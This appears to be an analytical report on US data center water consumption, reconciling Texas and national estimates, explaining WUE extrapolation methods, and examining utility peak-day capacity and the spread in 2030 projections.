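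Axios attributed the same 25 billion gallons to the University of Texas at Austin, but the figure comes from HARC. The university's white paper, COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, quotes it in its summary and cites HARC and the Texas Tribune, which also got the number from HARC. COMPASS, a research consortium at the university, used its own model to estimate 43.5 billion gallons for 2025, or about 0.75% of the state's water demand. This total also includes indirect water.

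Other figures in circulation are probably mistakes or early drafts. The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Is Still in Drought and AI Data Centers Are Quietly Guzzling* gave HARC's estimate for 2025 as 49 billion gallons about half a year before HARC published its paper. Slides by Kinney and Cook (2026), in *Thirsty for Data*, still showed that total in March 2026, split into 34 billion gallons of direct and 15 billion of indirect water use. The 34 billion figure is almost certainly too high, because Han and colleagues estimate that all US data centers together directly consumed 21 billion gallons in 2024.

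An earlier version of COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas* cited a Newsweek figure of 50 billion gallons for cooling alone. This looks like HARC's 49 billion rounded up, with the water used at power plants mistaken for cooling water. The same version put combined direct and indirect use at 5 billion gallons, which it called 0.4% of the state's total. Since 0.4% of that total is about 25 billion gallons, the 5 was probably a misprint. The revised version omits both the 50 billion and the 5 billion figures.

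### Why the two Texas studies differ

HARC's release doesn't split the 25 billion gallons into direct and indirect water, but other HARC documents allow a rough estimate of the split. *Thirsty Data* (Cook, 2026) puts the electricity demand of Texas data centers at more than 9,500 MW. For water demand, Kinney and Cook use LBNL's national average for direct water, 95 gallons per megawatt-hour (0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour). At a constant 9,500 MW, that rate gives 7.9 billion gallons of direct water a year, which leaves about 17 billion for power plants.

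COMPASS starts from 8,000 MW of installed capacity and applies the usual accounting equation to the share in use. It considers three types of facility:

| Case | Share of capacity in use | PUE | WUE (liters per kWh) | Direct water in 2025 (billion gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High efficiency | 90% | 1.10 | 0.76 | 11.5 |
| Base | 85% | 1.15 | 0.95 | 13.0 |
| Low efficiency | 75% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 14.7 |

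The last column follows from COMPASS's assumptions and averages 13 billion gallons. Subtracting this from the published total leaves about 30 billion for power plants. The two studies then compare as follows:

| | HARC (reconstructed) | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 83 | 58 |
| Direct water (billion gallons) | 8 | 13 |
| Indirect water (billion gallons) | 17 | 30 |
| Direct liters per kWh of total electricity | 0.36 | 0.85 |
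| Indirect liters per kWh of total electricity | 0.8 | 2.0 |

COMPASS's total is higher even though it assumes less electricity use, because it assigns more than twice as much water to each kilowatt-hour, both on site and at power plants. If HARC assumed that data centers draw less than 9,500 MW on average, its indirect water per kilowatt-hour would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

COMPASS's indirect figure for 2025 is hard to explain. The paper describes three possible mixes of power plants and gives a range of water factors for each fuel. Using the middle of each range and averaging the three mixes gives 0.33 gallons per kilowatt-hour, which reproduces COMPASS's average total for 2030 to within about 1%. The 2025 total requires 0.52 gallons per kilowatt-hour, more than the 0.47 for the mix with the most coal, gas and nuclear power. With the average mix, the 2025 total would be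 about 32 billion gallons.

Other evidence favors HARC's water intensities. The Sierra Club figures quoted earlier total 116 billion gallons consumed by Texas gas, coal and nuclear plants in 2024. Spread over the roughly 550 TWh the state generates a year, this is about 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the same as in the HARC reconstruction. For direct water, Microsoft's San Antonio data centers withdraw 0.29 liters per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, much closer to HARC's 0.36 than to COMPASS's 0.85. But Microsoft is only one company, and other operators in the state may rely more on cooling towers. The Sierra Club also puts direct use at 8 billion gallons in 2024, as Axios reports, but it may have used a similar average to calculate it.

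Both studies probably assume too much electricity use. The 83 TWh in the HARC reconstruction would be 43% of LBNL's total for all US data centers in 2024, and COMPASS's 58 TWh would be 30%. Installed capacity is usually well above average draw, and lists of Texas data centers may include Bitcoin mines, which LBNL's total excludes. If the real average draw were half of the 9,500 MW in the HARC reconstruction, HARC's water intensities would give about 12 billion gallons instead of 25 billion.

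### The share of Texas's water

Both studies compare data centers with the state's projected water demand, which is 5,861 billion gallons for 2025 in the 2022 state water plan. COMPASS lists data centers next to irrigation, cities, mining and power plants. But the plan's 304 billion gallons for steam-electric power plants already includes data centers' indirect water, so adding the data center total to the other categories would count that water twice.

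Using withdrawals would give a completely different share. COMPASS puts the grid's average withdrawal at 87 gallons per kilowatt-hour, mainly because once-through gas plants on the Gulf Coast take in huge amounts of seawater. For 58 TWh, that comes to about 5,100 billion gallons, nearly the state's entire water demand. The comparison would be meaningless because seawater isn't part of the supply that the state plan allocates.

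For 2030, HARC projects 29 to 161 billion gallons, based on two forecasts from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. ERCOT first forecast 77,965 MW of data center demand and later cut this to 22,175 MW. The low end of the range must also assume more efficient water use, because demand would more than double from 9,500 MW while water use would rise by only 16%. Each kilowatt-hour would therefore take about half as much water as in 2025.

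COMPASS projects an average of 223.6 billion gallons in 2030 and 345.5 billion in 2040. Its lowest capacity scenario for 2030 is 40,000 MW, 1.8 times ERCOT's lower forecast. UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026) gives the 2040 range as 3% to 9% of the state's water use and notes that it is hard to know how many planned facilities will be built.

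### New Mexico's figures come from a national average

Cook and Kinney (2026), in *Thirsty Data*, estimate water use for New Mexico's existing and planned data centers:

| | Electricity (TWh a year) | Direct (billion gallons) | Indirect (billion gallons) | Total (billion gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Planned, with today's type of grid | 75 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 23.6 |
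| Planned, with newer power plants | 75 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 10.0 |

The direct figures for New Mexico equal electricity use multiplied by 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, the same LBNL average as before. They do not reflect how the state's data centers are cooled or how dry its climate is. Scaling them up to the country by electricity use would reproduce LBNL's national average, and an analyst who didn't know this might mistake the match for independent confirmation of LBNL's estimate.

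The indirect figures depend heavily on the state's power plants. Replacing the old ones would cut indirect water consumption for the planned sites by 82%, and total consumption by more than half, without any change at the data centers.

### Differences in cooling and in the grid

A regional average reflects the cooling equipment that operators there use. Microsoft's US locations withdraw from 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in Boydton, Virginia, to 1.03 in Phoenix. Applying either value to the whole country would mean assuming that every data center has the same equipment and weather as that site.

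Even a single site's water use can be hard to estimate without knowing its cooling system. Kinney and Cook calculate that the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, would use 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year with water-cooled chillers, but 0.6 to 1.3 billion with chillers that can release heat into either water or air. The city uses an average of 22 million gallons a day, or 8 billion a year, so the water-cooled chillers would use 61 to 95% as much water as the city does now.

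The city's water utility expects the campus to use far less. An official told the Texas Tribune that the closed-loop system would take 8 million gallons to fill and would then need some additional water, though he couldn't say how much. He didn't expect it to greatly reduce the city's supply. COMPASS's base case would assign the same campus about 1.9 billion gallons of direct water use a year, over 200 times the initial fill.

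State figures for indirect water use scale to the nation even less well, because water use per kilowatt-hour varies more between grids than between cooling systems. At Texas's rate of 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, power plants would have consumed about 140 billion liters to supply the 176 TWh that US data centers used in 2023. LBNL's national estimate is nearly 800 billion liters, higher mostly because of hydropower, which supplies little of Texas's electricity. California's rate of 0.5 would give 88 billion liters, and the Pacific Northwest's 7.9 would give 1,390 billion.

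### Incomplete records

Metered records from utilities would be better than assumed averages, but they rarely cover a whole region. In 2024, the Texas Water Development Board sent nearly 70 data centers a survey asking how much water they used each month and who supplied it. State law required them to answer, with a maximum fine of $500 for not replying, but only a third replied, according to the Texas Tribune.

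COMPASS cites an industry directory that lists 297 operating data centers in Texas, so the replies, which covered about 23 sites (a third of 70), represent at most about 8% of them. The covered sites may also be unrepresentative, since an operator with low water use has less reason to keep it private. Large sites are more likely than small ones to stand out in a utility's records, and sites with their own wells may not appear there.

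Suppose an analyst has water records for sites that use a third of a state's data center electricity, and those sites have an average WUE of 0.3. If the other sites could have any WUE from 0 to 1.3, the state's average could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.97. Even with accurate meters at the recorded sites, the state's average would remain very uncertain.

To calculate a WUE, an analyst also needs electricity data for the same buildings and year as the water records, and the electric utility is usually a different organization from the water supplier.

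### New sites and planned sites

Today's records mostly cover buildings designed before liquid-cooled AI racks became common, so an estimate of growth needs a separate WUE for new sites. COMPASS's revised paper describes cooling towers as "being phased out due to water use concerns", while the earlier version called them the workhorses of modern data centers. But its model uses the same three WUEs for 2025, 2030 and 2040. Its projections of direct water use are too high if new sites in Texas use dry cooling, as much of the growth in AI could, but would be too low if most new operators chose towers to save electricity.

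Water allotments are an even poorer guide to actual use than old records. Utilities have to plan for the hottest days, so an operator may secure a daily allotment far above its average daily use. Meta's 1-gigawatt Indiana site has secured 8 million gallons a day. Using that amount every day would take 2.9 billion gallons a year, or about 1.3 liters per kilowatt-hour at full load. If the site used its full allotment on 30 days and no water on the others, the annual average would be 0.10 liters per kilowatt-hour.

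Lists of planned sites also include some that will never be built. New Mexico's planned data centers would use 47 times as much electricity as its existing ones, and one 7-gigawatt project in Lea County accounts for about 65% of the planned capacity. If that project fell through, the direct estimate would drop from 7.1 billion gallons to about 2.5 billion. Another project, in Socorro, has already been withdrawn. Adding up lists from different states could also count the same demand more than once if a developer applies in several places but builds in only one.

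### Dry cooling where water is scarce

Low water use in a region may reflect limited supply rather than low demand. Masanet lists water availability and cost among the main factors in choosing a cooling design, along with climate, heat load, space and energy. Google, for example, chose to air-cool one site because of the Colorado River shortage.

Abilene may be a similar case. The city already uses 22 million gallons a day and could hardly have supplied another 13 to 21 million, so water-cooled chillers may never have been a realistic option for the campus. The same company could choose differently in a city with plenty of water and expensive electricity.

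It is risky to extrapolate from a dry region to a wet one, or the reverse. An analyst who applied the near-zero WUE of dry-cooled desert sites to the Midwest would miss the water used by operators there who chose cooling towers because water is cheap. An analyst who applied the WUE of a humid region's cooling towers to a desert would be assuming a water supply that the desert may not have.

### Two regions applied to the same national load

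In 2023, one operator's data centers in Northern Virginia had a WUE of 0.14. Microsoft's evaporatively cooled data centers in Phoenix had a WUE of 2.24 in 2022. The table applies each value to the 126 TWh of IT electricity that LBNL estimates for all US data centers in 2023. It also includes the Phoenix value of about 1.26 calculated earlier in this report, which is more recent and counts withdrawals.

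| Region used for the whole country | WUE | National direct water (billion liters) | Billion gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, 2023 | 0.14 | 18 | 5 |
| Phoenix, 2022 | 2.24 | 282 | 75 |
| Phoenix, year to June 2025 | 1.26 | 159 | 42 |

The first two totals differ 16-fold, although both are calculated from real company data and the same amount of electricity. LBNL's own estimate for 2023, 66 billion liters, falls between them. Changing only the year of the Phoenix data cuts the national total by 44%, so data from even a suitable region can produce a wrong national total if cooling there has since changed.

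Averaging the two regional figures, 0.14 and 2.24, gives 1.19, which would put the national total at 150 billion liters. That would be right only if half of the country's IT electricity went to sites like those in Virginia and half to sites like those in Phoenix.

### How to extrapolate from regional data

A better method divides data centers into groups with similar climate, cooling design and age, and estimates a WUE for each group. The national total is then:

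**direct water = sum over all groups of (IT electricity × WUE)**

Weighting by electricity matters because a simple average counts large and small sites equally. Microsoft's six US locations listed earlier have a simple average of 0.45 liters withdrawn per kilowatt-hour, but together they withdraw 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. The simple average is about a quarter too high because Boydton and Des Moines use more than half of the electricity but little water per kilowatt-hour.

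Scaling by the number of data centers is worse. Texas has 484 of the 4,982 US data centers in the Baxtel directory, so scaling up COMPASS's figure of 13 billion gallons of direct water use in Texas would give about 134 billion gallons for the country, more than six times Han and colleagues' estimate for 2024. Much of the error comes from COMPASS's own assumptions, but the count also gives a server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus and includes unfinished sites.

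The next table applies the grouped calculation to the same 126 TWh. The shares of electricity are invented for illustration, and the WUE ranges are loosely based on the company data and simulations described earlier.

| Group | Share of IT electricity | WUE | Direct water (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers, hot dry climates | 5% | 1.3–2.2 | 8–14 |
| Cooling towers, other climates | 25% | 0.9–1.4 | 28–44 |
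| Evaporative assistance, hot dry climates, older sites | 3% | 1.5–2.3 | 6–9 |
| Evaporative assistance, hot dry climates, newer sites | 2% | 0.8–1.3 | 2–3 |
| Evaporative assistance, other climates | 35% | 0.1–0.2 | 4–9 |
| No evaporative cooling | 30% | 0–0.05 | 0–2 |

The total is about 49 to 81 billion liters, a much narrower range than the one from two regions. The range includes LBNL's 66 billion, but because the shares are invented, the overlap isn't evidence for either number. In this calculation, sites with cooling towers outside hot dry climates account for more than half of the total, so measuring a few more of them would narrow the range more than measuring another desert site with an extreme WUE.

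The shares also need a range because analysts know little about them, and LBNL had to infer them mainly from equipment sales. Moving 10% of the electricity from sites without evaporative cooling to towers in other climates would add 11 to 17 billion liters.

Regional records are most useful here for finding the WUEs of particular groups of data centers and for testing estimates. An analyst can estimate a state's water use from its mix of groups, then compare the result with metered totals that were not used in the estimate. In a projection, existing sites should keep their own WUEs unless operators plan to refit them, and each planned site needs a cooling design and a probability of being built. Analysts need to calculate indirect water use separately for each local grid.

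## Peak-day demand on public water systems

A utility has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when lawns, homes and data centers all use a lot of water, so it sizes its treatment plants, pumps, tanks and mains for that day, with a margin for fires, droughts and long heatwaves. Even an accurate annual figure for a region therefore doesn't show whether its water systems can supply a new data center.

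Suppose two customers each use 36.5 million gallons a year. One draws 100,000 gallons every day. The other draws little for most of the year but 1 million gallons on the hottest day, so the water system needs ten times as much capacity to serve it.

### Peaking factors

A customer's peaking factor is its highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. It is 1 for the first customer above and 10 for the second. Han and colleagues give a typical range of 1.5 to 2.5 for all of a utility's other customers combined. In a development district in Lebanon, Indiana, water agreements imply factors of 1.06 for a drug factory, 1.49 for housing and 3.0 for a hospital.

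Data centers with evaporative cooling usually have higher factors, but operators rarely publish daily figures. Han and colleagues pieced together these values from utility records, plans and water agreements:

| Location | Cooling | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | Cooling towers | 2.19 | Inferred from monthly measurements |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Cooling towers | 2.21 | Measured for a whole pressure zone |
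| West Des Moines, Iowa | Evaporative assistance | At least 6.45 | Inferred from monthly measurements |
| Prince William County, Virginia | Mixed | 10 | Measured for all data centers on one utility's system |
| Leesburg, Virginia | Evaporative assistance | About 8 | Planned |
| Lebanon, Indiana | Evaporation on hot days | At least 6.3 | Planned |
| Wisconsin | Evaporative assistance for non-AI servers | Over 30 | Planned |

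None of these figures is a measured daily value for a single data center. The figure for The Dalles covers a pressure zone (a part of the pipe network that operates at one pressure) where a data center uses most of the water. Other customers in the zone probably have steadier demand, so the data center's own factor may be higher than 2.21.

The highest month's use was 1.46 times the average month's in Phoenix and 4.30 times in Iowa. Han and colleagues multiplied both ratios by 1.5, a minimum adjustment from regulatory guidance, to estimate use on the highest day. The adjustment may be too large for Phoenix, because cooling towers evaporate similar amounts from one July day to the next. It is more plausible for Iowa, where a site with evaporative assistance may need a lot of water on some summer days and none on others. The Iowa site was its utility's largest customer in 2025, in a city of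 about 70,000 residents, according to Ren.

The planned values depend on assumptions about average use. Meta's agreement for its Indiana site lists a peak of 8 MGD and an average of 4 MGD, a peak-to-average factor of 2. Han and colleagues consider the listed average a placeholder and instead estimate an average of at most 1.27 MGD, assuming the site will match the company's existing US data centers, which withdraw 0.20 liters per kilowatt-hour. For Leesburg, they compare one campus's water allocation with the company's average WUE across Northern Virginia, so the factor of 8 partly reflects differences between sites.

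The Wisconsin factor comes from the plan for a single site, the AI campus described earlier, which would evaporate water for at most about 5% of the year. The plan requests 700,000 gallons a day, but average use is expected to be about 23,000 gallons a day.

### Lower annual use, higher peaking factor

A data center that evaporated the same amount of water every day would have a peaking factor of 1. If it evaporated that amount on only 73 days a year, its peaking factor would be 5, and if it did so on only 20 days, the factor would be about 18. Using water on fewer days lowers the average without changing the peak, so a site can greatly reduce its annual use and still need a large pipe.

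A high peaking factor doesn't necessarily mean a high peak, though. The next table follows Han and colleagues' calculation for a 100 MW IT load, assuming that a site consumes 75% of the water it withdraws:

| | Cooling towers | Evaporative assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Annual WUE | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Peaking factor | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| WUE on the highest day | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Withdrawal on the highest day (MGD) | 2.5 | 0.8 |

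Evaporative assistance cuts annual water use by 88% but peak-day withdrawal by only about two-thirds. For planning, Han and colleagues round 0.8 million gallons per day (MGD) up to 1 MGD. They halve that figure for sites whose liquid-cooled servers can run warmer, which gives the low end of their 0.5 to 2.5 MGD range.

The tower figure probably includes a generous margin, since towers evaporated about 2.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, not 3.0, in the hot, dry hour worked out earlier. Han and colleagues also suggest that a 100 MW load in a hot climate could need more than 5 MGD, citing monthly WUEs above 9 in Arizona. Removing the servers' heat by evaporation can't account for that much water, so the metered water may have included other uses, or the towers may have drained unusually large amounts.

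Han and colleagues propose a metric called peak WUE to make peaks visible. It is the highest daily ratio of water consumed to IT electricity. According to an article from Caltech, many state disclosure bills leave it unclear whether the reported data would help a community judge if a proposed site fits within local water limits.

### From annual withdrawals to national capacity

Han and colleagues estimate the capacity that all US data centers need by applying one peaking factor to their national withdrawal totals:

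**capacity = annual withdrawal / 365 × peaking factor**

Annual water consumption for hyperscale and colocation data centers is estimated by multiplying their IT electricity use by their water usage effectiveness (WUE). Dividing consumption by the share of withdrawn water that each type consumes (77% for hyperscale and 79% for colocation) gives annual withdrawal. A peaking factor of 4.5, the same in every year, is then used to estimate peak-day demand.

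With low growth in IT load and constant WUE, withdrawals rise from 24.8 billion gallons in 2024 to 81.3 billion in 2030. Average daily withdrawal rises from 68 to 223 MGD, and multiplying by 4.5 gives a capacity of 306 MGD in 2024 and 1,003 MGD in 2030. The difference, 697 MGD, is the new capacity needed. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Yearly fall in WUE | New capacity, low growth (MGD) | New capacity, high growth (MGD) | Value (billion dollars) |
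|---|---|---|---|
| None | 697 | 1,451 | 7–58 |
| 5% | 431 | 972 | 4–39 |
| 10% | 227 | 604 | 2–24 |

The dollar values are based on a cost of $10 million to $40 million per MGD, drawn from 17 water projects. Expanding a treatment plant alone cost $7 million to $9 million per MGD, while a Virginia project that needs a new water source would cost about $37 million per MGD. A news release by Danelski gives the total as $10 billion to $58 billion, but the paper's range at constant WUE starts at $7 billion. The totals include the value of capacity whether or not it already exists, so they aren't a forecast of construction spending.

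Han and colleagues compare the new capacity, which reflects data centers' demand on their highest day, with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 MGD. On an average day, the new data centers would withdraw 155 to 322 MGD, or roughly 15 to 32% of the city's supply.

### How sensitive the estimate is

The factor of 4.5 comes mainly from Northern Virginia, where a regional water study estimated an actual factor of 3.5 to 3.7 for many data centers combined. Adding a 25% reserve brings this to about 4.5. Without the reserve, the constant-WUE range would be about 560 to 1,160 MGD.

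Northern Virginia has many dry-cooled sites, so its peaking factor may not suit regions with other cooling systems. Because the national estimate multiplies average use by a single factor, it can overestimate the capacity needed for sites with cooling towers, which have lower peaking factors, and underestimate it for sites with evaporative assistance, which have higher ones.

The scenarios with improving WUE probably underestimate peak demand. Operators often lower WUE by evaporating water on fewer days, which raises the peaking factor, but the calculation keeps the factor at 4.5. If WUE fell by 10% a year and the factor rose to 6.5 by 2030, the new capacity needed would be about 460 to 1,030 MGD instead of 227 to 604. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the factor may rise and say their range of growth rates partly allows for this.

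Slower growth would lower the estimate. LBNL's 2026 update implies 476 TWh of IT electricity use in 2030, which would require roughly 850 MGD of new capacity if WUE stayed constant.

### How much capacity utilities have to spare

The most recent nationwide survey of spare capacity is EPA's from 2006. Han and colleagues use it to calculate the average gap between what treatment plants can produce and what they produce on their highest day:

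| People served | Average spare treatment capacity (MGD) |
|---|---|
| 3,301–10,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 0.84 |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 |

A 100 MW data center with cooling towers could need 2.5 million gallons of water a day, about three times the average spare capacity of a public water system serving 10,001 to 50,000 people. Only the largest systems had enough spare capacity, on average, to supply a site like Meta's in Indiana.

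The survey is 20 years old. Han and colleagues argue that little has changed, because utilities expand gradually as their populations grow. They point to California, where a state loan program generally limits funding for expansions to 10% above current peak demand. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't replace a new survey. Averages also don't show how many utilities have far more capacity than others of their size, and developers can look for those utilities.

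A few recent records suggest that public water systems have little spare capacity. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000, had 0.65 million gallons per day (MGD) reserved for new industrial users in March 2026. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center requested about 6 MGD, more than the system could supply.

Treatment plants are only one possible bottleneck. Leesburg's system had enough total capacity, but Microsoft still agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements to secure about 0.64 million gallons per day (MGD). Another data center needed only about 0.1 MGD but had to pay for $5.4 million in upgrades, including a new pumping station.

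Spare capacity can matter even where data centers use little water today. Loudoun Water in Northern Virginia had less than 30 MGD available in 2022. Han and colleagues estimate that the data centers it serves would need 20 to 50 MGD if they all switched to evaporative cooling. The data centers' peak demand in 2024 was 10.9 MGD because most use dry cooling. Some may have chosen it partly because the utility couldn't promise them more water.

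### Whether the estimate overstates the need

Operators often request more water than they expect to use, in case of extreme heat or faster growth. Han and colleagues' national estimate for 2024 implies about 2.2 MGD of capacity per 100 MW of IT load, while Loudoun's data centers withdrew 0.27 MGD per 100 MW on their highest day. Dry cooling probably explains most of this eightfold gap, but the national estimate also includes a reserve that may never be used.

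Capacity that a utility reserves for one customer limits what it can offer others, even if that capacity goes unused. In California, regulators can restrict new connections once a utility has promised all its capacity, even if actual demand is still around 70% of what the system can deliver. The estimate is therefore better read as the capacity utilities would have to set aside than as the amount of water they will deliver.

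The hottest day falls on different dates in different places, so the country's data centers would never draw the full 1,451 MGD at once. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most can't send water to distant neighbors, so each needs enough capacity for its own peak. The national sum is useful for showing the scale of construction and cost, but not for judging whether a particular town has enough water.

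A storage tank that fills overnight can supply extra water during a short afternoon peak, but long heatwaves require much more storage. A site that for two weeks needed 1 MGD more than its utility could deliver would have to store 14 million gallons. Han and colleagues therefore regard tanks as only a partial solution, and suggest also moving computing work to other regions during heatwaves.

Storage may be more practical for sites with extremely high peaking factors, because they use so little water over the year. The planned Wisconsin site would use about 8.4 million gallons annually, so a reservoir could in principle hold a full year's supply and refill at 23,000 gallons a day. The operator would have to weigh the reservoir's cost and the work of keeping its water clean against the cost of a 0.7 MGD connection.

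Companies often pay for the upgrades they need, which makes it less likely that residents will bear the cost. A planned Google data center in Virginia would need roughly $300 million in water infrastructure, and local officials expect the company to pay. Han and colleagues recommend that companies add as much capacity as they take, a goal they call "Pipe Neutral". To meet it, a company that took 1.2 MGD of a town's 2 MGD of spare capacity would have to add 1.2 MGD elsewhere in the system.

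Payment doesn't always protect residents from higher rates or solve the problem quickly. Newton County expected upgrades for industrial demand and other growth to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless it found outside funding. Because construction takes time, Meta's Indiana site may have to wait until 2031 for its full allotment. Natural supply is also limited. Ren told Danelski that "money can't buy more snowpack," and finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years or more.

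Utilities can also refuse to supply data centers with high peak demand. In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works said it would consider more data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak water use.

Operators accept these costs because evaporation reduces their peak electricity demand. Han and colleagues value the water capacity for a 100 MW load at $12.5 million to $62.5 million, and compare it with $37 million to $71 million for the 30 MW of generators that evaporation would replace. But the 30 MW figure assumes 200 MW of IT capacity. At 100 MW, evaporation would replace only 15 MW of generators, worth about $19 million to $35 million, so neither option is clearly cheaper.

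### Where direct water use meets water stress

A utility with large treatment plants can still run short of water if its river or aquifer runs low. Analysts usually map this risk with Aqueduct, a World Resources Institute atlas that scores water stress from 0 to 5 by comparing water demand with renewable supply. A score of 3 or more means high stress.

Guidi and Dominici matched their 472 hyperscale sites to river basins and Aqueduct scores. They call a basin a hotspot for direct water if it meets two conditions:

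- Its data centers consume more cooling water than the median for basins with hyperscale sites.
- Water stress is high in the basin or in one next to it.

Most of the hotspots are in the western and south-central United States. Separately, the 16 highest-ranking of the 85 basins with hyperscale sites account for 51% of direct water use. These basins were ranked regardless of water scarcity, so the figure does not mean that half of direct use falls in stressed basins.

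The map also can't show which sites use the most water for their size, because every site has the same assumed WUE. Virginia has about 21% of the mapped capacity and Arizona about 4%, so Virginia ranks far higher for direct water use. But if every hyperscale site in Virginia withdrew as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's data centers in Boydton, and every one in Arizona as much as Microsoft's in Phoenix, Arizona's sites would withdraw about 1.7 times as much in total as Virginia's.

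Other studies count the data centers in water-stressed areas rather than measuring their water use. Cooley and Shimabuku cite one that found that nearly a third of US data centers are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, and another that found that two-thirds of those built or in development since 2022 are in high-stress areas. The higher share among newer data centers is a reason for concern, but both shares count a dry-cooled site the same as one with cooling towers. The two shares also aren't a reliable measure of the trend, because the studies may define stress differently.

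A town can have plenty of water nearby but little spare capacity in its water system. Port Washington, Wisconsin, is on Lake Michigan, but its water utility had less than 2 MGD of remaining capacity when a developer requested 1.2 MGD. The request reportedly triggered upgrades costing more than $100 million. The developer says the water is for fighting fires. Such cases may become more common as data centers move out of cities. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which 87% of existing data centers were in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones were in rural areas, where water systems tend to be smaller.

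## Why projections for 2030 differ up to 24-fold

National estimates of data center water use differ partly because they measure different things. The table lists the main estimates by year, coverage and kind of water.

| Estimate | Year | Data centers covered | Water counted | Billion liters | Billion gallons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL | 2023 | All | Direct consumption | 66 | 17.4 |
| LBNL | 2023 | All | Indirect consumption | About 800 | 211 |
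| LBNL | 2028 | Hyperscale only | Direct consumption | 60–124 | 16–33 |
| Han and colleagues | 2024 | Hyperscale and colocation | Direct consumption | 73–86 | 19–23 |
| Han and colleagues | 2030 | Hyperscale and colocation | Direct consumption | 128–433 | 34–115 |
| Han and colleagues | 2030 | Hyperscale and colocation | Direct withdrawal | 163–556 | 43–147 |
| Guidi and Dominici | Year to March 2026 | 472 hyperscale sites | Direct consumption | 17–160 | 4–42 |
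| Guidi and Dominici | Year to March 2026 | 472 hyperscale sites | Indirect consumption | 188–291 | 50–77 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yearly average, 2024–2030 | AI servers only | Direct and indirect consumption | 731–1,125 | 193–297 |
| Masanet (illustration) | 2030 | All | Direct and indirect consumption | 405–9,670 | 107–2,555 |

No two rows in the table have the same year, coverage and kind of water, so a difference between two figures doesn't necessarily mean the analysts disagree. Ceres's figure of 3.4 trillion gallons isn't in the table because it covers withdrawals, and only in seven states.

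The last row, unlike the others, is meant to show how far apart two analysts' totals could be if both took their numbers from published work. Masanet changed only the inputs and kept the year, the coverage and the kind of water the same. The higher total is about 24 times the lower one.

### How the 24-fold range arises

Both totals come from the usual accounting equation. The low and high inputs are:

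| Input | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 | EPRI's low and high scenarios |
| WUE | 0.22 | 2.5 | Low: Xiao and colleagues. High: Jha and colleagues, and LBNL's 2016 report |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | Same as for WUE |
| EWIF | 1.11 | 7.6 | Low: Guidi and Dominici, without hydropower. High: same as for WUE |

In the low case, each kilowatt-hour of IT electricity consumes 0.22 liters of water on site and 1.04 × 1.11 = 1.15 liters at power plants. Multiplying the sum by 295 TWh gives about 405 billion liters. In the high case, the amounts are 2.5 liters on site and 1.75 × 7.6 = 13.3 liters at power plants, and multiplying their sum by 612 TWh gives about 9.7 trillion liters. Power plants account for 84% of the water in both cases.

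IT electricity differs by a factor of 2.1 between the two cases, and water per kilowatt-hour differs by a factor of 11.5. Multiplied together, these factors give the 24-fold gap. Better forecasts of electricity use would therefore remove only the smaller part of the gap.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from each end.

| Input changed | Low case with the high value (billion liters) | High case with the low value (billion liters) |
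|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 9,670 |
| IT electricity | 841 | 4,661 |
| WUE | 1,078 | 8,274 |
| PUE | 638 | 6,367 |
| EWIF | 2,397 | 2,719 |

EWIF has the largest effect on the total, whether we start from the low case or the high case. Changing it alone multiplies the low total by about six. WUE matters much less in the high case, because power plants use so much water that even a large saving on site barely changes the total. But WUE is the main source of the gap in direct water use, which is 65 billion liters in the low case and 1,530 billion liters in the high case, also a 24-fold difference.

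The 24-fold range reflects different possible assumptions and is not a forecast. Masanet doesn't say how likely either end is, and nobody has published either total as a projection. Published inputs could produce an even wider range. Masanet cites an EPRI summary of nine projections that put total US data center electricity use in 2030 at 235 to over 1,000 TWh. Electricity inputs that far apart would widen the gap in water use to about 50-fold.

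### Testing the extremes

At a PUE of 1.75, a data center turns 1.75 kWh of electricity into heat for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. Removing all that heat by evaporation would take about 2.6 liters of water, so an on-site WUE of 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour would require evaporation to remove 96% of the heat, on average, across all U.S. data centers over the whole year. In cooling towers, evaporation removes around 84% of the heat under typical design conditions and less in cool weather, and many sites have no towers.

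None of the 12 companies in Han and colleagues' data had a WUE above 1.36. If the 2.5 included blowdown, evaporation would need to remove only about 72% of the heat at four cycles of concentration, but Masanet classes the 2.5 as consumption. Either way, 2.5 is almost five times LBNL's own 2023 average of 0.52 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity.

The low value, 0.22 liters per kilowatt-hour, assumes a broad shift to advanced liquid cooling by 2030. Amazon already reports a lower WUE, but 0.22 would be hard to reach as a national average. Smith and colleagues put data center electricity at 192 TWh in 2024 with an average PUE of 1.45, which implies about 132 TWh of IT electricity. At 0.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, that load consumes about 69 billion liters a year, more than the 65 billion in the low case. To reach the low case, existing sites would have to cut their use or close, even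 if every new data center used no water.

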